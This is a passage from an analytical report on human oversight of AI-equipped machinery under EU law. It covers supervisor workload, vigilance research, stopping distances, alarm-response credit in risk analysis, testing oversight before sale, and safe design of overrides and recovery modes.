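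If the camera network fails, the supervisor can no longer see the vehicles, so the function must block any order to start or move. Read literally, the rule also requires it to block the order to stop, because the condition about seeing covers all three orders. The annex's general section on stop controls, including emergency stops, doesn't resolve this because it does not apply to a machine's travelling function. The sensible reading is that a function without a view is no longer properly active, so the vehicles may not keep operating and should bring themselves to a safe state. The text supports that reading only indirectly, and a maker still has to decide whether one broken camera stops one vehicle or all ten.

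If the supervisor steps away briefly, for example to fetch coffee, the vehicles can reasonably keep running as long as alerts reach a handset. If the supervisor goes home, the better view is that they can't, because nobody is then responsible for supervision. A manufacturer can design the system to enforce this distinction by requiring the supervisor to log in and to acknowledge alerts within a set time.

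How many vehicles one person can handle depends on how often they need help and for how long. Assume that each running vehicle calls about once an hour, at random, and stands still until the supervisor has finished with it. If a call takes *h* minutes on average, with the wide spread that simple queueing models assume, the share of the shift during which the supervisor is busy, *B*, follows from

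1 / (1 − B) = Σ [10! / (10 − n)!] × (h / 60)ⁿ, summed over n from 0 to 10,

and the average wait before help starts is 10h / B − 60 − h minutes.

| Average time per call | Supervisor busy | Average wait for help |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 46% of the shift | 2 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 70% | 7 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 96% | 35 minutes |

The wait rises much faster than the length of the calls. If a vehicle has stopped in front of a box, a seven-minute wait only reduces production, but if its load has pinned someone against a rack, the same wait could kill them. That alert therefore has to go to the front of the queue, and the vehicle needs a way to release the person without waiting for the office. One supervisor for ten vehicles is defensible only if a stopped vehicle is nearly always safe and the system can identify the exceptions.

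Towards the end of the shift, a badly wrapped load begins to lean. No sensor measures the angle of the load, so no alert goes out. The Regulation requires alerts for "unforeseen" situations, but a machine can report only what it can detect. It might detect a symptom, such as an unusual shift in weight. Otherwise the danger goes unnoticed unless the supervisor happens to open the right camera view. A person assigned to watch that vehicle all night would be more likely to see it, but the flexible reading does not require one.

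### Three kinds of oversight in the draft standard

The draft European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, also treats constant watching as one option among several. The contents list published by DIN gives three categories of measure, each with its own subclause:

- *Retrospective review*, in which people examine what the system did afterwards. The warehouse manager might go through the night's near misses each morning and find that one aisle accounts for most of them.
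- *Alert-triggered intervention*, in which the system or another device calls a person. The vehicle that stopped for the fallen box is an example.
- *Continuous monitoring*, in which a person follows the operation as it happens, perhaps while a vehicle carries an unusual load past an open loading dock.

The warehouse examples are only illustrations, and the categories can be combined. Alerts deal with hazards that the sensors recognise, while a morning review can reveal the leaning load that produced no alert. The review comes too late for that load, but it can help prevent the same problem with later ones.

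The draft appears to treat the choice between the categories as part of risk management. Its subclauses under that heading cover identifying risk scenarios, the reaction timeframe, and selecting and documenting the measures. That order suggests that the maker would first work out what could go wrong and how quickly, then decide what kind of oversight would help. Another subclause covers "overload and conflict", which seems to fit the supervisor with a queue of waiting vehicles.

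Subclause 5.2.4 covers cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, probably including a vehicle that must brake within half a second of detecting someone. It is unclear from the heading what the maker must do instead. The clause could let the maker record that intervention is infeasible and rely on later review, or it could require an automatic safeguard that brings the system to a safe state in time. Machinery law already requires such a safeguard for these vehicles, since they must perform their safety functions by themselves.

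The draft also has a subclause on "limitations on residual risk" for measures that the deployer carries out. This could stop a maker from leaving a large risk for the worker on duty to manage, which would fit the principles of safety integration.

All of this may still change. DIN lists the committee on foundational and societal aspects of AI as responsible for the draft, and BSI's page shows four comments on it.

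### What the delegated act could settle

The Commission's delegated act must reflect Article 14 in machinery law, and it would be most useful if it defined monitoring. It could provide that a maker chooses between review, alerts and continuous watching based on the risk assessment, and that a machine which performs its own safety functions does not need a permanent watcher merely because it contains high-risk AI. That would address Orgalim's complaint without adopting its 2022 amendment.

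For autonomous mobile machines, the act could build on the supervisory function, but Article 14 includes the power to override an output, and the supervisor may only stop, start or move the machine to safety. A supervisor who sees that the AI has chosen a bad route therefore can't use this function to replace it with a better one. The Commission could allow the supervisor to choose among routes that the machine has already checked, or specify that this kind of override belongs at a separate control station. It should also make clear that a supervisor who loses the camera picture can still order a stop, provided that stopping leads to a safe state.

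The delegated act matters more for stationary machines than for mobile ones, because the supervisory function is covered in the chapter on mobility and doesn't apply to a fixed robot cell or a press. The act's wording will largely determine what monitoring means for high-risk AI in those machines.

Staffing is harder to settle this way, because the mandate leaves out the AI Act's duties for deployers. The act could require makers to state how many machines one supervisor can handle, based on measured call rates and handling times, but it could hardly make a warehouse hire a second supervisor. National governments could, because Article 5 of the Machinery Regulation lets them set rules to protect workers who use machines, as long as those rules don't allow changes to the machine that are incompatible with the Regulation.

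## Can a person keep watch and step in soon enough?

Continuous watching can satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act if the maker's risk assessment supports it. But it protects people only if the watcher is still paying attention when something goes wrong and has time to act. An ergonomics clause in machinery law discouraged long periods of watching well before the law mentioned self-evolving machines.

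### The ergonomics clause

Section 1.1.6 of Annex III to the European Union's Machinery Regulation requires makers to eliminate the operator's discomfort, fatigue and stress, or reduce them as far as possible. Makers must take at least seven principles into account. Three concern the body, such as room to move. The other four affect oversight:

- avoiding a machine-determined work rate
- avoiding "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration"
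- adapting the interface to the operators' foreseeable characteristics
- where relevant, making machines with self-evolving behaviour or varying autonomy respond suitably to people and communicate what they are about to do and why

Continuous monitoring conflicts directly with the principle on concentration. Requiring a person to approve every output can conflict with the principle on work rate. If a sorting robot proposes a grip every three seconds and waits for approval, the operator makes 1,200 decisions an hour at a pace the machine sets. The last two principles help oversight. A supervisor who can see the robot's next movement on a screen doesn't have to guess it by watching the arm, and can look away between movements.

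Makers only have to take the principles into account, so neither restriction is an absolute ban. A maker could justify ten minutes of close watching while a crane carries a load over a walkway. An eight-hour watch would need a much better reason, such as a serious hazard that no available sensor can detect. Article 14 requires oversight only as far as it is "appropriate and proportionate", so a maker can usually comply with both laws by designing oversight that doesn't depend on a long watch.

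The old Machinery Directive had the same two restrictions, and the European Commission's *Guidance on the application of the essential health and safety requirements* (2015) explains how to apply them. On work rate, it recommends that operators be able to start and stop the machine at any moment. On concentration, it states that vigilance begins to decline about 30 minutes into a watch. It recommends varied tasks, a change of posture at least once an hour, alarms that reach more than one sense, and feedback to operators on their performance. It also advises designers to aim for the best workload rather than the lowest, because only watching looks easy but leads to monotony and missed signals.

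### Mackworth's clock

The 30-minute figure comes from research on wartime radar operators. In 1943 the Royal Air Force wanted to know why its airborne operators were missing German submarines, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth built a laboratory version of their job. A pointer moved round a plain white dial in regular steps, and the watcher had to report its rare double jumps. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reports that each watch lasted two hours, and that detection fell by roughly 10 to 15 percent in the first half-hour and more slowly after that.

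Mackworth also tried remedies. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, but a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance reduced or removed the decline. In a later experiment, a 30-second interruption every five minutes had much the same benefit.

Psychologists still disagree about what declines during a long watch. Many use signal detection theory, in which a watcher receives varying amounts of evidence that something is wrong and reports a fault when the evidence passes a threshold called the *criterion*. Faults produce more evidence on average than normal operation, but the two distributions overlap. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between their averages divided by the standard deviation.

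Suppose d′ is 2 and the criterion lies halfway between the averages. The watcher then reports 84 percent of faults and raises a false alarm in 16 percent of quiet moments. If the watcher becomes more cautious and raises the criterion by half a standard deviation, detections fall to 69 percent and false alarms to 7 percent. If d′ drops to 1.5 and the criterion stays the same, detections also fall to 69 percent, but false alarms remain at 16 percent.

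The two causes need different remedies. A cautious watcher needs an easy way to act on a doubt, such as a button that slows the machine without halting production, while a less sensitive one needs a clearer signal. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1995 meta-analysis of 42 studies that found a loss of sensitivity in most of the 138 conditions tested, with an average effect size of 0.71. But Hemmerich and colleagues cite more recent experiments in which only caution and brief lapses of attention reliably explained the decline.

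According to Klein and Feltmate, the psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded that detection doesn't decline when the signal stays in place. Machine designers can therefore avoid much of the decline by using an alarm that stays lit until somebody acknowledges it. But a worker who steps in front of a vehicle may be visible for only a second before it hits them.

### Left-over tasks and automation bias

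Vigilance research studies how well people detect problems, but a supervisor also has to take over. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the rest, including dealing with the automation's failures. An operator who rarely runs a process by hand loses the skill to do so and has little recent knowledge of the process's state, yet has to take control when conditions are at their worst. The European Commission's guidance similarly gives "left over tasks" as an example of bad ergonomic design.

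Bainbridge's argument implies that better AI makes the supervisor's job harder. If a detector improves from one failure a day to one a year, the supervisor has few failures to notice and gets almost no practice at responding to them. The total risk still falls because the detector fails less often, but a maker shouldn't assume that the supervisor will catch the same share of failures as before.

The supervisor may also trust the machine too much. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed experiments on such overtrust in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). People monitored automation too little mainly when other tasks competed for their attention. When an automated aid was imperfect, they made *omission errors*, missing problems the aid hadn't flagged, and *commission errors*, following its wrong advice. Both experts and novices made these errors, and training or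 instructions did not prevent them.

These results cast doubt on Article 14's requirement that overseers be enabled to "remain aware" of automation bias. If instructions don't prevent the bias, and Mackworth's urging didn't keep anyone alert, a warning on the supervisor's screen is weak protection. Information from another source would be better. If the screen draws a box round each person the AI has detected, someone the AI has missed has no box, and the supervisor is more likely to miss them too. A separate laser scanner that marks every unexplained object would give the supervisor a reason to look.

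Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that effective overseers need the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and the right intentions. Control over their actions includes being able to keep paying attention. A job supervising a fleet of autonomous vehicles fails this condition, in their example, when the work is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Replacing the supervisor won't fix that, because the problem is the job.

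The review found mixed evidence. Operators have sometimes caught automation errors. In one promising design, the system produces a short list of answers that has a known probability of containing the right one. If the list has one entry, the system proceeds, and if it has several, a person chooses. People given the short list chose more accurately on certain tasks. The person sees only the doubtful cases, which suits an AI that picks castings from a bin better than one that has to brake for people.

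### People supervising robots, cranes and process plant

Newer studies come closer to industrial work. According to *Attune* (2026), remote operators of machines such as pavement delivery robots spend long periods in front of camera feeds, watching continuously or waiting for alerts.

In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to supervise a simulated tracked robot exploring four tunnels. Every participant saw the same recorded run and could intervene once by giving the robot a new point to drive to. The researchers then simulated what the robot would have done next and measured how much more of the tunnel it covered.

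Intervention generally helped in three of the four tunnels. In the other, the robot did better alone because it made its one serious mistake late in the run and few participants recognised it. Overall, the five experienced and eleven intermediate participants improved on the robot's performance. The eleven novices stepped in earlier, and their results did not differ significantly from leaving the robot alone. Yet novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, about the same as the experienced group's 6.8, so a maker can't use a supervisor's confidence as evidence of skill. Most participants, especially the novices, wanted the robot to ask for help, which supports designs based on alerts.

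Operators in process plants already rely on alarms. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) put 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, in charge of a simulated formaldehyde plant. One group had no aids, the second had prioritised alarms, the third also had on-screen procedures, and the fourth had AI advice as well. Participants faced two simpler faults and a harder one, in which they had to keep a reactor from overheating for 18 minutes while alarms flooded in.

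| Aid added | Two simpler faults | Alarm flood |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritised alarms | No significant change in errors | Fewer errors, but less accurate cooling settings |
| On-screen procedures | Faster response in one fault; no significant change in errors | No significant change in errors |
| AI advice | Faster reaction and recovery; no significant change in errors | No significant change in errors |

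The AI advice helped people act sooner on the simpler faults but had little measurable effect on the hardest one. With just over 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. The clearest gain in safety came from ranking alarms by importance, an older idea, when operators had the most alarms to deal with.

Better interfaces can also free up attention. In *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (2026), 16 people picked up rocks with a robot arm, sometimes while monitoring something else. They took 47.65 seconds per rock with a joystick, and 18.43 seconds when they used their gaze to help direct the arm and left more of the movement to automation. The extra monitoring slowed joystick users proportionally more, by about 8 percent. This modest difference suggests that a person who doesn't have to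 steer every movement has more attention left for watching.

At a construction trade fair, 78 professionals operated a crane by remote control using the system described in *From construction machines to remote construction robots*. They gave it an average workload score of 33 on a 100-point scale, which the system's developers class as low to medium. Because these operators were controlling the crane, the score doesn't measure the strain of watching a crane that runs itself.

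Other designs avoid long watches by having a person approve one stage at a time. The robot in *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025) starts each step only after the operator has validated the last, although the operator remains mainly responsible for noticing faults. In *Intent-driven LLM ensemble planning for flexible multi-robot manipulation*, people approved a robot's ordered task list before it moved. In a small pilot of 14 requests, their workload was low, at 15 out of 100, and getting from request to action took an average of 198 seconds, compared with about 300 for manual planning. This kind of approval suits choosing a plan while the robot can stand still for three minutes, but it is too slow for stopping a moving arm.

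### From the laboratory to the factory

Laboratory results exaggerate the problem in some respects. Mackworth's watchers had nothing else to do, and the signal they were watching for vanished at once. Factory supervisors talk to colleagues and answer calls, and interruptions like these restored attention in the experiments. Most factory alarms also stay on.

In other respects, laboratory conditions make monitoring easier than it is at work. Typical vigilance experiments present about 30 signals an hour, whereas a good safety detector might go months without missing anyone. Experiments last two hours at most, compared with eight for a shift. Participants also know that researchers are testing them. Jiang and colleagues' participants expected the robot to get into difficulties, so the study measured their judgement better than their ability to stay alert.

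The choice of participants limits many studies. *Real-Time Fatigue Monitoring Using sEMG and HRV Sensors for Industrial Operators* concerns nuclear plant operators, but its participants were 23 male students because licensed operators are hard to bring into a laboratory. The researchers caution that the results may not apply to operators.

Klein and Feltmate report that about half of some 30 signal detection studies from the 1970s took place in industrial settings. Those studies supported the earlier laboratory finding that watchers become more reluctant to report a signal as time passes. The same effect probably occurs in factories, but its size doesn't carry over from the laboratory, so a maker can't use a miss rate from Mackworth's clock in a risk assessment for a driverless forklift.

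### Two metres ahead

For fast hazards, even perfect attention may not be enough. A vehicle travelling at speed v, with a reaction time t and braking deceleration a, stops within

d = vt + v² / 2a.

Suppose, for illustration, that a warehouse vehicle travels at 1.5 metres per second and, once its brakes act, slows by 1.5 metres per second every second. The first term in its stopping distance is the distance it covers before the brakes act.

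| Who reacts | Reaction time | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic detector | 0.1 s | 0.15 m | 0.75 m | 0.90 m |
| Supervisor already watching this vehicle | 2 s | 3.00 m | 0.75 m | 3.75 m |
| Supervisor called from another task | 5 s | 7.50 m | 0.75 m | 8.25 m |

If somebody is standing 2 metres ahead, the automatic system stops the vehicle 1.1 metres short of them. If the vehicle relies on the watching supervisor instead, it hits the person at full speed after 1.3 seconds, before the brakes have acted, so stronger brakes would make no difference. To avoid the collision, the supervisor would have to react within 0.83 seconds, including the camera's delay and the time needed to notice the person, decide, press the button and send the command.

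The maker could slow the vehicle instead. At about 0.87 metres per second, the supervisor, who takes 2 seconds to react, could step in just soon enough. But that cuts the speed by more than 40 percent, and it still works only if the supervisor is looking at the right vehicle.

Two seconds is also a generous assumption for a person who has to take over unexpectedly. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) describes how people disengage during long routine monitoring, then face a sudden heavy workload when a rare hazard appears. They have to notice what is there, understand it and predict what happens next.

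Researchers on automated driving allow more time. In the experiments in *Evolution mechanism and progressive reshaping model of driving behaviors*, the car signalled the driver to take over 4 or 5 seconds before a predicted collision, at speeds of 60 to 100 km/h. The researchers chose those warning times to create emergencies, so the experiments are not evidence that 5 seconds is enough. A quick reaction may also be a poor one. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) therefore measures both reaction time and the quality of the takeover, using objective data and the driver's own rating to assess quality. For a machine, the equivalent is to check that the supervisor pressed the right control and brought the right vehicle to a safe state.

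### A fault that takes an hour

The same supervisor can be very useful when a fault develops slowly. Suppose the vehicle's camera can recognise a person 6 metres away when its lens is clean, but oil mist clouds the lens. The range falls by 1 metre every 15 minutes, reaching 2 metres after an hour. The vehicle still stops within 0.9 metres, so nobody is in immediate danger, but the safety margin is shrinking.

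The maker could place a dummy figure beside the vehicle's route and record, on each lap, the distance at which the detector recognises it. An alarm set at 4 metres would sound after half an hour, 30 minutes before the range fell to 2 metres. A technician who needs 10 minutes to get there and clean the lens would finish with 20 minutes to spare. Nobody has to watch the vehicle, and the alarm stays on until somebody deals with it. If nobody does, the vehicle can stop automatically when the range reaches 2 metres.

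Besides cleaning the camera, the technician may notice that the mist comes from a leaking machine nearby and is clouding all the other cameras in the aisle.

### How much credit an alarm response earns

Chemical plants have dealt with this kind of problem for decades, and their engineers estimate how likely an operator is to fail. In *layer of protection analysis*, or LOPA, they estimate how often a dangerous event would begin and multiply that by the probability that each safeguard fails when needed. They commonly give one credit for an operator's response to an alarm. *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* equates one credit with a failure probability of 0.1, so counting the operator as a safeguard lowers the estimated risk by a factor of ten.

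Suppose the lens clouds over dangerously ten times a year, and the automatic stop fails once in a hundred demands. With the stop alone, the vehicle will run with a dangerously short detection range about once in ten years. Adding a technician with a failure probability of 0.1 makes it once in a hundred years:

10 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.01 times a year.

The technician's contribution is worthwhile, but the automatic stop reduces the risk ten times as much.

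The multiplication is valid only if the safeguards are independent. If the program that measures the detection range triggers both the alarm and the automatic stop, one fault can disable both, and failures could be far more frequent than once in a hundred years. The maker would need a second way to trigger the stop, such as a separate sensor that measures light scattered by dirt on the lens.

Process Improvement Institute's *LOPA and Human Factors* sets four conditions for crediting a safeguard. The safeguard must be independent of the cause and of the other safeguards, capable of preventing the harm in time, properly maintained, and proven to achieve the failure probability claimed for it. Human error is hard to estimate and measure on site, which is partly why some companies don't credit people as safeguards at all.

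A worked example from the Process Improvement Institute (2026) applies the test to storage tanks that feed a vaporiser. If an operator does not switch tanks in time, the flow stops. The ordinary level reading and its alarm do not count as safeguards, because they are part of what went wrong. A second pair of level readings, from the plant's safety system, triggers another alarm with more than 60 minutes left to switch. The analysts accept the operator's response to that alarm as a possible safeguard if it is quick enough, and recommend describing it in a troubleshooting guide.

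By this test, the supervisor of the warehouse vehicle earns no credit for saving the person 2 metres ahead, because a 2-second response is too slow to count as capable. The technician dealing with the clouded lens has plenty of time and could earn the usual credit. Logerot, in *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, questions whether companies do enough to ensure that the operator succeeds 90 percent of the time. The instrument has to work and the alarm has to sound before the operator can do anything.

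Britain's safety regulator, HSE, treats these questions as part of functional safety. Its *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* lists two standards as relevant good practice: IEC 61511, on functional safety in the process industry, and IEC 62682, on alarm management. Machine makers have no duty to follow either, but both offer a more disciplined starting point than assuming that an operator will notice a problem.

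### Testing oversight before sale

A maker that relies on human oversight ought to test that oversight before selling the machine. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* contrasts two methods. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm that there is a stop button and that the overseer has been trained. Or researchers can have real overseers monitor the system for a set time and see whether they detect errors, intervene when needed and correctly override bad outputs. Checklists take little effort, but an auditor using one can approve oversight that doesn't work. Trials give better evidence, but they need specialists, their results may not apply to another workplace, and they may need repeating after software updates or staff changes.

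Combining a checklist with trials makes sense for machinery. An inspector can use the checklist to confirm that the stop command works and the alarm is audible above the noise. The maker should then run trials for anything that depends on human performance. It could borrow the method in *Simulation-based Testing of Foreseeable Misuse by the Driver* (2025), which exposes drivers in a simulator to system failures and operating limits and estimates how likely they are to cope. The simulator doesn't move, so drivers can't feel the car's motion, and a forklift simulator might have the same shortcoming.

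The number of trials depends on the claim. Suppose the maker wants 95 percent confidence that the technician fails to respond properly to the clouded-lens alarm less than one time in ten. If there are no failures in n independent trials, the maker needs

0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.05,

which gives 29 trials. If there is one failure, the maker needs 46. Showing that the technician fails less than one time in a hundred would take 299 trials without a single failure, which helps explain why claims for human safeguards usually stop at a factor of ten.

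Running all 29 trials in one eight-hour shift would spoil the test, because a fault every 17 minutes would keep the technician alert and expecting the next one. It would be better to insert one fault at an unannounced time in each of 29 ordinary shifts, with several technicians whose experience differs. Some faults should occur at night, and some while the technician is already dealing with another alarm. The maker should record the time to a safe state, any wrong actions, and any interventions when nothing was wrong. AESIA's forced-error mode, in which a system deliberately produces some wrong outputs, could supply the faults as long as nobody is in danger.

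Testing can continue after sale. *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations* (2017) describes how to collect plant data and directly measure how often operators fail to respond. Section 1.1.2 of the European Union's Machinery Regulation already requires makers to design machines so that users can test the safety functions, where applicable, and to supply any special equipment needed for testing. A vehicle maker could include a drill that triggers the lens alarm and times the technician's response. If technicians in one warehouse regularly take 40 minutes when the maker assumed 10, the maker or the warehouse can set the alarm to sound earlier or make the vehicle stop sooner.

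## When an override makes a machine less safe

A technician who cleans a vehicle's clouded camera lens restores the vehicle's protection, but a supervisor who decides that the camera is wrong and orders the vehicle to drive on removes it. Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of intervention. It lists the powers to disregard, override and reverse an output, whether the output makes a machine move or stop. But the AI that falls most clearly into the high-risk class performs a safety function, such as detecting people, so overriding its output can send a vehicle towards a person.

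### Ordering a stop and ordering the machine on

Suppose a person-detecting AI has stopped a warehouse vehicle. Let v_D be the highest speed the detector allows, which is zero when it detects someone and 1.5 metres per second otherwise. Let v_P be the speed a human supervisor asks for. As long as both limits apply, the vehicle travels at

v = min(v_D, v_P).

A supervisor who orders a stop sets v_P to zero. This can only slow the vehicle, so it adds protection even if the supervisor has misread the situation. To make the vehicle continue, the supervisor has to remove v_D from the formula, because the minimum would otherwise stay at zero, and then only the supervisor's judgement protects anyone in the aisle.

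Overrides may be unsafe even when the supervisor has good judgement. Suppose the detector stops a fleet 200 times a month, 190 times for reflections and loose plastic wrap and 10 times for people who are hard to make out on the screen. If the supervisor judges 95 percent of both kinds correctly, they give about 181 orders to continue each month, and on average one order every two months sends a vehicle towards a person. Because more than 99 percent of the orders are harmless, it seems to the supervisor from experience that the detector is usually wrong and that overriding it is safe.

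Perez notes that overseers also override correct outputs because of *algorithm aversion*, a distrust of machines that is the opposite of automation bias. He adds that the safest design sometimes has the machine stop itself before calling a person, or even overrule the person, as some certified flight-control systems do to keep an aircraft within its limits.

Article 14 can be read as allowing the two orders to be treated differently. Its stated aim is to prevent or minimise risk, and it grants the overseer's powers only "as appropriate and proportionate". A maker can therefore let anyone stop the vehicle, but let someone overrule the detector only under conditions that replace the lost protection. No official guidance confirms this reading, and the Commission could usefully include it in the delegated act.

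### What machinery law allows when a safeguard is off

Annex III of the European Union's Machinery Regulation already covers the removal of protection. Under section 1.4.1, guards and protective devices must not be easy to bypass or disable. They must also let people carry out essential work, if possible without removing the guard or disabling the device. Section 1.4.3 adds that if part of a protective device fails or is missing, the moving parts must stop or be unable to start. Unplugging the vehicle's camera must therefore stop the vehicle or prevent it from starting.

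The ban in section 1.2.1 on hazardous changes to settings also applies to the detector. Suppose the vehicle brakes whenever the detector is at least 50 percent confident that a person is present. Neither a supervisor tired of false stops nor a learning system may raise that threshold to 90 percent if the vehicle would then fail to brake for people.

The law allows some work with a safeguard disabled, as long as the mode selector meets the four conditions in section 1.2.5. The European Commission explained the purpose of each condition in its guide to the old Machinery Directive, which contained nearly the same clause. The new guide does not yet cover this section, but IBF Solutions reports that some of the explanations published so far follow the old guide's structure and numbering.

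| What the selector must do | Purpose | Effect on the stopped vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Disable all other modes | Rules out their use in the meantime | The AI planner cannot drive |
| Allow hazardous movement only through a control that needs sustained action | Keeps the operator in full control | The vehicle moves only while someone holds a button |
| Allow it only at reduced risk, without hazards from linked sequences | Makes up for the missing protection | The vehicle crawls, and its arrival does not start a conveyor |
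| Prevent sensors from triggering hazardous functions | Prevents unexpected movement | The vehicle doesn't drive off when the camera's view clears |

If a machine can't meet all four, the maker has to build other protective measures into it. According to the European Commission, instructions, warnings or training alone aren't enough. The Commission also rules out devices that are easy to defeat, such as a pressure-sensitive mat for the operator to stand on. A maker may use an access code instead of a lockable switch. A selection method whose failure could be dangerous counts as part of the safety control system.

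### How often people bypass safeguards

Many people disable safeguards without any such mode. Germany's statutory accident insurers surveyed 839 people, mostly safety professionals, between 2020 and 2022. In DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, respondents estimated that companies had defeated safeguards on 27.2 percent of their machines, temporarily on 17.2 percent and permanently on 10 percent. The estimate for wood and metal companies was 39.6 percent.

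Workers most often defeated safeguards to get a job done. Asked which tasks most often led to this, 63.3 percent of respondents named finding and clearing faults, 52.1 percent named setting up and 51.1 percent named repairs. During such work, people need to see the machine move and to control it precisely. DGUV points out that they have an incentive to defeat the safeguard if the manufacturer has provided no adequate safe operating mode for the task.

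Of the respondents, 25.7 percent knew of an accident at their company caused by a defeated safeguard, and half said a superior had known about a safeguard being defeated. Where managers tolerated the practice, 36.8 percent reported an accident, compared with 17.9 percent elsewhere. More than a fifth had seen the manufacturer's staff defeat a safeguard during commissioning or servicing.

These figures are estimates from people the insurers reached through trade fairs, seminars, journals and social media, so people who worry about the problem may be overrepresented. The accident figure is the share of respondents who knew of at least one accident, not a rate per machine or per year. The link with management tolerance is only a correlation. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) attributes about 10,000 injuries a year in Germany to manipulated safeguards, some of them fatal, but that too appears to be an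 estimate.

Bypassing may have become less common. Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006), in *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, questioned about 1,000 safety experts and investigated about 200 machines. They found that at least 37 percent of stationary industrial machines were affected, according to an announcement on the DGUV website. In the newer survey, 57.3 percent of respondents believed that bypassing had declined over ten years. The two studies recruited people differently, so the fall from 37 to 27 percent is only weak evidence of a trend.

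Neither study measured how often people bypass AI detectors, but the newer survey suggests that people are less likely to defeat a safeguard that doesn't hinder their work. About 45 percent of respondents said that workers frequently or permanently defeated movable guards. Only 15 percent said so of protective devices such as light barriers, which workers generally find less of a hindrance. Respondents rated "intelligent safeguards" as the most promising remedy. These include cameras that can tell people from machinery, and control systems that detect when someone has defeated a safeguard.

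An AI detector loses that advantage if it keeps stopping the vehicle unnecessarily. Suppose it checks ten images a second, or 288,000 in an eight-hour shift, and one image in 100,000 causes a false stop. Each vehicle then has about three false stops a shift, and a fleet of ten has about 29. If restarting a vehicle takes four minutes, the fleet loses nearly two hours of vehicle time every shift, and somebody will be tempted to tape over the camera or bypass it some other way.

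The international standard on interlocks, the devices that stop a machine when a guard opens, treats bypassing as a design problem. ISO's *Safety of machinery — Interlocking devices associated with guards* (2024) includes guidance on minimising foreseeable defeat, and the previous edition contained a method for identifying workers' incentives to defeat an interlock. The standard is about guards, but the same approach would suit AI detectors. A maker would count the false stops in each task, estimate how much time they waste, and reduce their number before asking workers not to bypass the camera.

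The new edition also covers *trapped-key* systems, in which a worker must take a key out of the machine's control to open the gate. The machine can't run without the key, so a colleague outside can't restart it while the worker has the key inside. Drives and Controls' *New edition of ISO 14119* says there should also be suitable means of escape and emergency release. A worker inside a locked enclosure needs a way out even if the control system is keeping it locked. According to BSI's *Safety of machinery. Interlocking devices associated with guards*, the European version now has an amendment dated 2026.

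### A lawful override for a safety AI

Makers of conventional safeguards already provide a limited override. Pallets leaving a robot cell have to pass through its light curtain, so sensors recognise an approaching pallet and suspend the curtain while it passes. Engineers call this *muting*. If a pallet gets stuck in the beam, the curtain stops the machine, which then can't clear the pallet because the beam is still blocked.

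The standard IEC 62046 deals with this through a *mute-dependent override*. According to the help pages for PLCnext, an automation platform, which cite the 2008 edition, this is a manual function for clearing objects that block the zone, and it may be used only where the possible danger is calculable. It can be activated only when at least one muting sensor is active, the protective equipment has switched off, or both, so nobody can leave it on in case a pallet gets stuck later. The later edition, IEC (2018), has a clause with the same name.

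The four conditions in section 1.2.5 can serve as the general rule for overriding an AI detector, with the light curtain override as a precedent. The maker of the warehouse vehicle could add a recovery mode for a trained technician, who would walk to the vehicle, check the aisle, unlock the mode and hold a button to drive at 0.2 metres per second. The mode would suspend the AI detector, but the speed limit and the contact bumper would keep working. Similarly, the European Commission says that when a guard is open, hazardous parts that nobody needs to reach must remain safeguarded.

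One objection is that section 1.2.5 mainly suits an operator who is close to the danger and can let go of the control. A passer-by round the corner cannot stop the vehicle this way, so the technician needs to see the vehicle's whole path. Section 1.2.2 similarly requires that, before a machine starts, the operator can check that nobody is in the danger zone, or that the control system prevents starting while someone is there. Where neither is possible, the machine must give a warning early enough for people to get away or prevent the start.

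The maker can plan a special mode without foreseeing every reason the detector might stop by mistake. Crawling past a reflection is no different from crawling past a cobweb on the lens, so the maker can assess the risk of the crawl once and let people use it for either.

The model doesn't work for machines that can't move at reduced risk. Some mechanical presses complete their stroke once the clutch has engaged, and holding a button doesn't change the force on a hand. If an AI camera has blocked such a press, a command to continue would remove the protection. The maker then has to provide another safeguard or make the press stay stopped until someone has cleared the cause. Overriding the detector is not "appropriate" there in the sense of Article 14.

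A recovery mode can also become an approved way to bypass the detector. It should end automatically after a short distance, say two metres, and the detector should be active again before the vehicle returns to normal speed. Section 1.2.5 doesn't require this, but if the mode doesn't end automatically, the technician could drive the length of the warehouse with the detector off.

### When the stop itself does harm

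So far, stopping has been the safe choice, and for a vehicle on a level, empty floor it is. But a crane can injure someone because it has stopped. If the trolley is moving at speed v and halts at once, a load on a rope of length L swings forward by roughly

x = v√(L / g),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 1 metre per second, with a 10-metre rope, the load swings about a metre past the point where the trolley stopped. Someone standing half a metre from the load when the operator pressed the button is inside that arc. The crane should slow the trolley gradually if it has room, and keep the load off the ground until the swing has died down. If the crane holds steel plate with an electromagnet, cutting the power drops the plate.

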